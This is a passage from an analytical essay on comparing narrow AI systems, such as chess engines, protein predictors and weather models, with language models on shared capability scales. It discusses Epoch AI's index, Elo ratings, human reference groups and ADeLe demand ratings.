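The engine cannot read the first question, yet its estimated capability is higher than the 2.65 that Ho and colleagues found for GPT-5. Solving one more puzzle in a hundred would raise the estimate to 3.30, a gain about as large as the gap between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5. If it solved every puzzle, no finite capability would fit, and the estimate would depend entirely on the penalty that the fitting program applies to large values.

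Suppose the analyst gives the chess engine zeros on language benchmarks, each with difficulty 2 and slope 2, and keeps every difficulty and slope fixed. With three zeros, the best-fitting capability is 1.26, which predicts 63% in chess and 18% on each language benchmark. With ten zeros, it is 0.99, which predicts 50% in chess and 12% on each language benchmark. Neither set of predictions matches the engine's scores, and the capability estimate depends on how many language benchmarks the analyst includes.

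Chess Puzzles is one of 59 benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, and probably the only one a chess engine could take. The index requires at least four scores, so it would exclude the engine unless enough chess benchmarks were added.

More chess tests would measure chess better, but they would not show how the engine does on history questions. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) built *ChessQA*, a broader benchmark, because they considered existing tests of language models' chess too narrow. Even a perfect chess benchmark would give the analyst no results from the engine outside chess, and therefore no evidence that could contradict the 87%.

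### What these tests permit

Chess tests do permit a direct comparison at chess. Kolasani and colleagues had their strongest models play Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable skill. They used its approximate ratings on chess.com, an online chess site, to place the models on the Elo scale. A player rated R has an expected score against an opponent rated Rᵢ of

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rᵢ − R)/400)),

where a draw counts as half a win. This is the Rosetta Stone equation with the opponent's rating as the difficulty and the same slope for every opponent. The best model, o3 at its low setting, had a rating of about 758, slightly above the site's average. Against the engine at level 10, rated 1375, its expected score is about 3%. Models improved quickly after that. In an update from September 2025, Saplin, in *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, reported that GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player.

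Among language models, chess may also reflect general ability. Kolasani and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation between results at chess and on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and Epoch AI thinks its chess puzzles plausibly measure spatial reasoning and planning. But a factor loading estimated from language models describes systems that learned chess along with everything else. A chess engine searches and evaluates positions with methods its developers built for chess, so it can improve without getting better at planning anything else. Statistical methods cannot correct this failure of measurement invariance, because the engine has no results on the tests that could serve as anchors.

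Biology's tests are less useful for comparing specialist systems with language models. Written questions about proteins test whether a language model knows biology, while a structure predictor outputs coordinates, which evaluators compare with structures measured in the laboratory. A language model could run AlphaFold as a tool and submit its coordinates, but the score would measure the two systems together. Chemistry has tasks that a specialist and a generalist could both attempt. ChemLLMBench asks models to predict the products of reactions and to generate molecules, and GPT-4o answered only 27% of a sample from it correctly. A program built to predict reactions could attempt the reaction questions, so its score on them could be compared with a language model's.

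### People as the common reference

People can play chess and answer history questions, so their scores could in principle connect the two tests even if no single AI system can take both. An analyst might report that an engine plays chess better than 99.9% of people and that a language model knows more history than 99%. Comparing percentiles in this way is a form of alignment, so it would match the engine's chess percentile to an excellent history score, even though the engine has no history score.

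The reference also depends on which people take part. The average player on chess.com is probably much better than the average adult, since many adults don't play. Small samples of experts aren't a stable reference either. Epoch AI gave five players 20 puzzles each. Players rated 2400 and 2035 both solved 75%, while one rated 2265 solved 50%. With 20 puzzles, a score of 75% has a 95% interval from about 53% to 89%, so we can't tell from these results which rating a given score represents.

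Hardly anyone could serve as a reference for predicting protein structures, because people do not normally work out a protein's shape from its sequence in their heads. An analyst could instead use the time a laboratory needs to determine the structure, but that would compare a calculation with an experiment.

### Separate scales without a total

An analyst can avoid these conversions by giving each domain its own scale. The engine would have an Elo rating, the protein predictor a measure of how accurately it places atoms, and the language model a factor score from its own battery of tests. The analyst would not combine them into a total. Each number would help someone choose a system for that domain.

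In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only the model's capability, using results from one domain. A chess index built this way would again give the engine in the example a score of 2.95. The score would be labelled "chess", but its unit would still come from how language models' scores on different benchmarks rise together. Elo ratings don't need such a unit because they depend only on the results of games.

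The disadvantage is that separate scales do not measure breadth. A list with one high score might describe a narrow system or one that nobody has tested on the other scales, so the list also needs to include what the system could not attempt.

### Rating what each task demands

The most ambitious alternative describes tasks by what they require, instead of by which systems solve them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced one such method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a March 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in April 2026.

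ADeLe has 18 scales, each running from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how much material it contains. A question about where someone will look for an object that another person has secretly moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

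An item's level is the lowest *l* for which at least 95% of groups of 10ˡ people would include someone who answers it correctly. Zhou and colleagues specify the highest such *l*, but that definition doesn't work because larger groups are more likely to include someone who succeeds. Level 3 then covers items that roughly 0.3% to 3% of people can solve. They did not measure these rates. They used figures on educational attainment as a rough guide for the knowledge scales, extended the rule to the other scales, and left proper calibration to later work.

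GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average agreement index of 0.86 with the consensus of five human annotators, and 0.7 usually counts as good. All five annotators were co-authors of the paper, so the agreement may be lower among people who did not help develop the method.

The researchers then tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they took the items at each level whose demands on the other scales were no higher, and fitted a curve to the success rates. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It answered 62% of the relevant items correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest items would have lowered that percentage to below 40% but left the ability at 4.3.

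Zhou and colleagues also trained a separate predictor for each model to estimate its chance of success on an item from the item's ratings. They measured the predictors' accuracy with the AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Items to predict | AUC | Average error in predicted success rates |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Items from tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
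| Items from benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of each question did about as well as the ratings on familiar tasks and slightly worse on new ones, at 0.79. The ratings therefore carry over to new tasks, though their advantage is small. They also take far less computing power to use and are easier to interpret.

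### Demand ratings and population factors

Zhou and colleagues criticise factor analysis because its results depend on which systems are in the sample. The ADeLe Team, in an essay promoting ADeLe, adds that a factor cannot capture an ability that nearly all models of a generation have or nearly all lack. The team makes a similar objection to Epoch AI's index, whose scale can shift as models and benchmarks change. ADeLe calculates a system's abilities from that system's results alone.

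The criticism is right about what factors can detect, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why studies disagree. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, while Ilić found one in early work. The team attributes the difference mainly to changing populations and limited test batteries, but a sample of 29 models and different rules for counting factors could also have produced it.

ADeLe also depends on populations in other ways. Its levels refer to people, GPT-4o rated the items, and the researchers discarded benchmarks that the best language models of the time already found too easy. These choices affect which abilities the battery can measure well, but they do not make one model's ability depend on another model's score.

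The published tests cover only text and language models. Zhou and colleagues note that their scales exclude robotics and systems that work with images, and do not fully cover skills such as navigation. The ADeLe Team writes that others can extend the method to such systems, but this is only a proposal. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a later paper on language models, also uses the prompt as its unit of analysis. It describes the ratings as the requirements that a fully competent solver of a prompt must meet.

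A deeper difficulty is that the ratings could overstate a chess engine's reasoning ability. Suppose that hard chess puzzles rate 4 for logical reasoning. If the engine takes only these puzzles and solves 98% of them, its estimated ability in logical reasoning will be above 4. But Zhou and colleagues suggest the same level for a verbal question about how several categories overlap, which the engine cannot read. The rating describes the ability a general solver would need, and the engine can solve the puzzles without having that ability outside chess.

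The analyst could count the logic questions as failures, but the engine's success rate at level 4 would then depend on the mix of items. It would be about 10% if chess puzzles made up a tenth of the items and about 60% if they made up six-tenths. The main advantage of an ADeLe ability is that changing the number of easy and hard items does not affect it, but that advantage does not extend to a system that solves one kind of level-4 item and fails every other kind. Demand ratings would still be useful, because they would show that the system had completely different results on items with similar demands, and so lacked the general ability named on the scale.

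### Broad models within one science

Some systems cover many tasks within one science. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere trained Aurora, a model they described in *Nature* in 2025, on a large collection of weather and climate data. They then fine-tuned it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves, tropical cyclone tracks and weather at high resolution. Developers often call such systems scientific foundation models because one round of general training supports several later uses.

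Aurora is broader than a program that forecasts only waves. If enough forecasting systems were tested in all four areas, their scores might produce a general factor of forecasting, and it would be reasonable to expect a system that scored high on that factor to do well on a fifth kind of forecast. The factor would have no known relation to the one in language models, even if both explained the same share of variance.

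How broad Aurora looks depends on how finely the battery divides forecasting into separate tests. Aurora could attempt 80% of a battery with four forecasting tests and one language test, but only 20% of a battery with one forecasting test and four language tests. Aurora is also fine-tuned separately for each application, so any single version may be narrow even though the shared base model and the method of adapting it are broad.

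### Whether inability should count

One view is that systems like these should not be placed on a common factor. A chess engine has no scores outside chess, so any factor score for it would come from how the analyst handles the missing results, as the range from −3.1 to 3.3 shows. Language models also have missing results when the test battery is designed for other kinds of systems. For example, if structural biologists built a battery mainly from tests that require accurate atomic coordinates, they could enter zeros for most language models and call them narrow.

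The opposing view is that a zero is the most informative score the engine could get, because narrowness means being unable to do most things. Leaving out every test that a system cannot take removes the evidence of its narrowness and favors systems with restricted interfaces. A code model that attempts a history test and scores 30% would look worse than an engine that cannot attempt it.

The first view is more convincing about the factor score, and the second is more convincing about breadth. An engine's inability to answer history questions is a real limit on its breadth over any range of tasks that includes history. But that doesn't justify treating the inability as a score 4.7 standard deviations below the mean, or letting a strong chess result offset it. An analyst can record "cannot attempt" for each such test, keep this separate from a score of 0% on an attempted test, and note whether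 a neutral adapter would have helped. The analyst could then classify the engine as narrow over a stated range of tasks without assigning it a score on the general factor.
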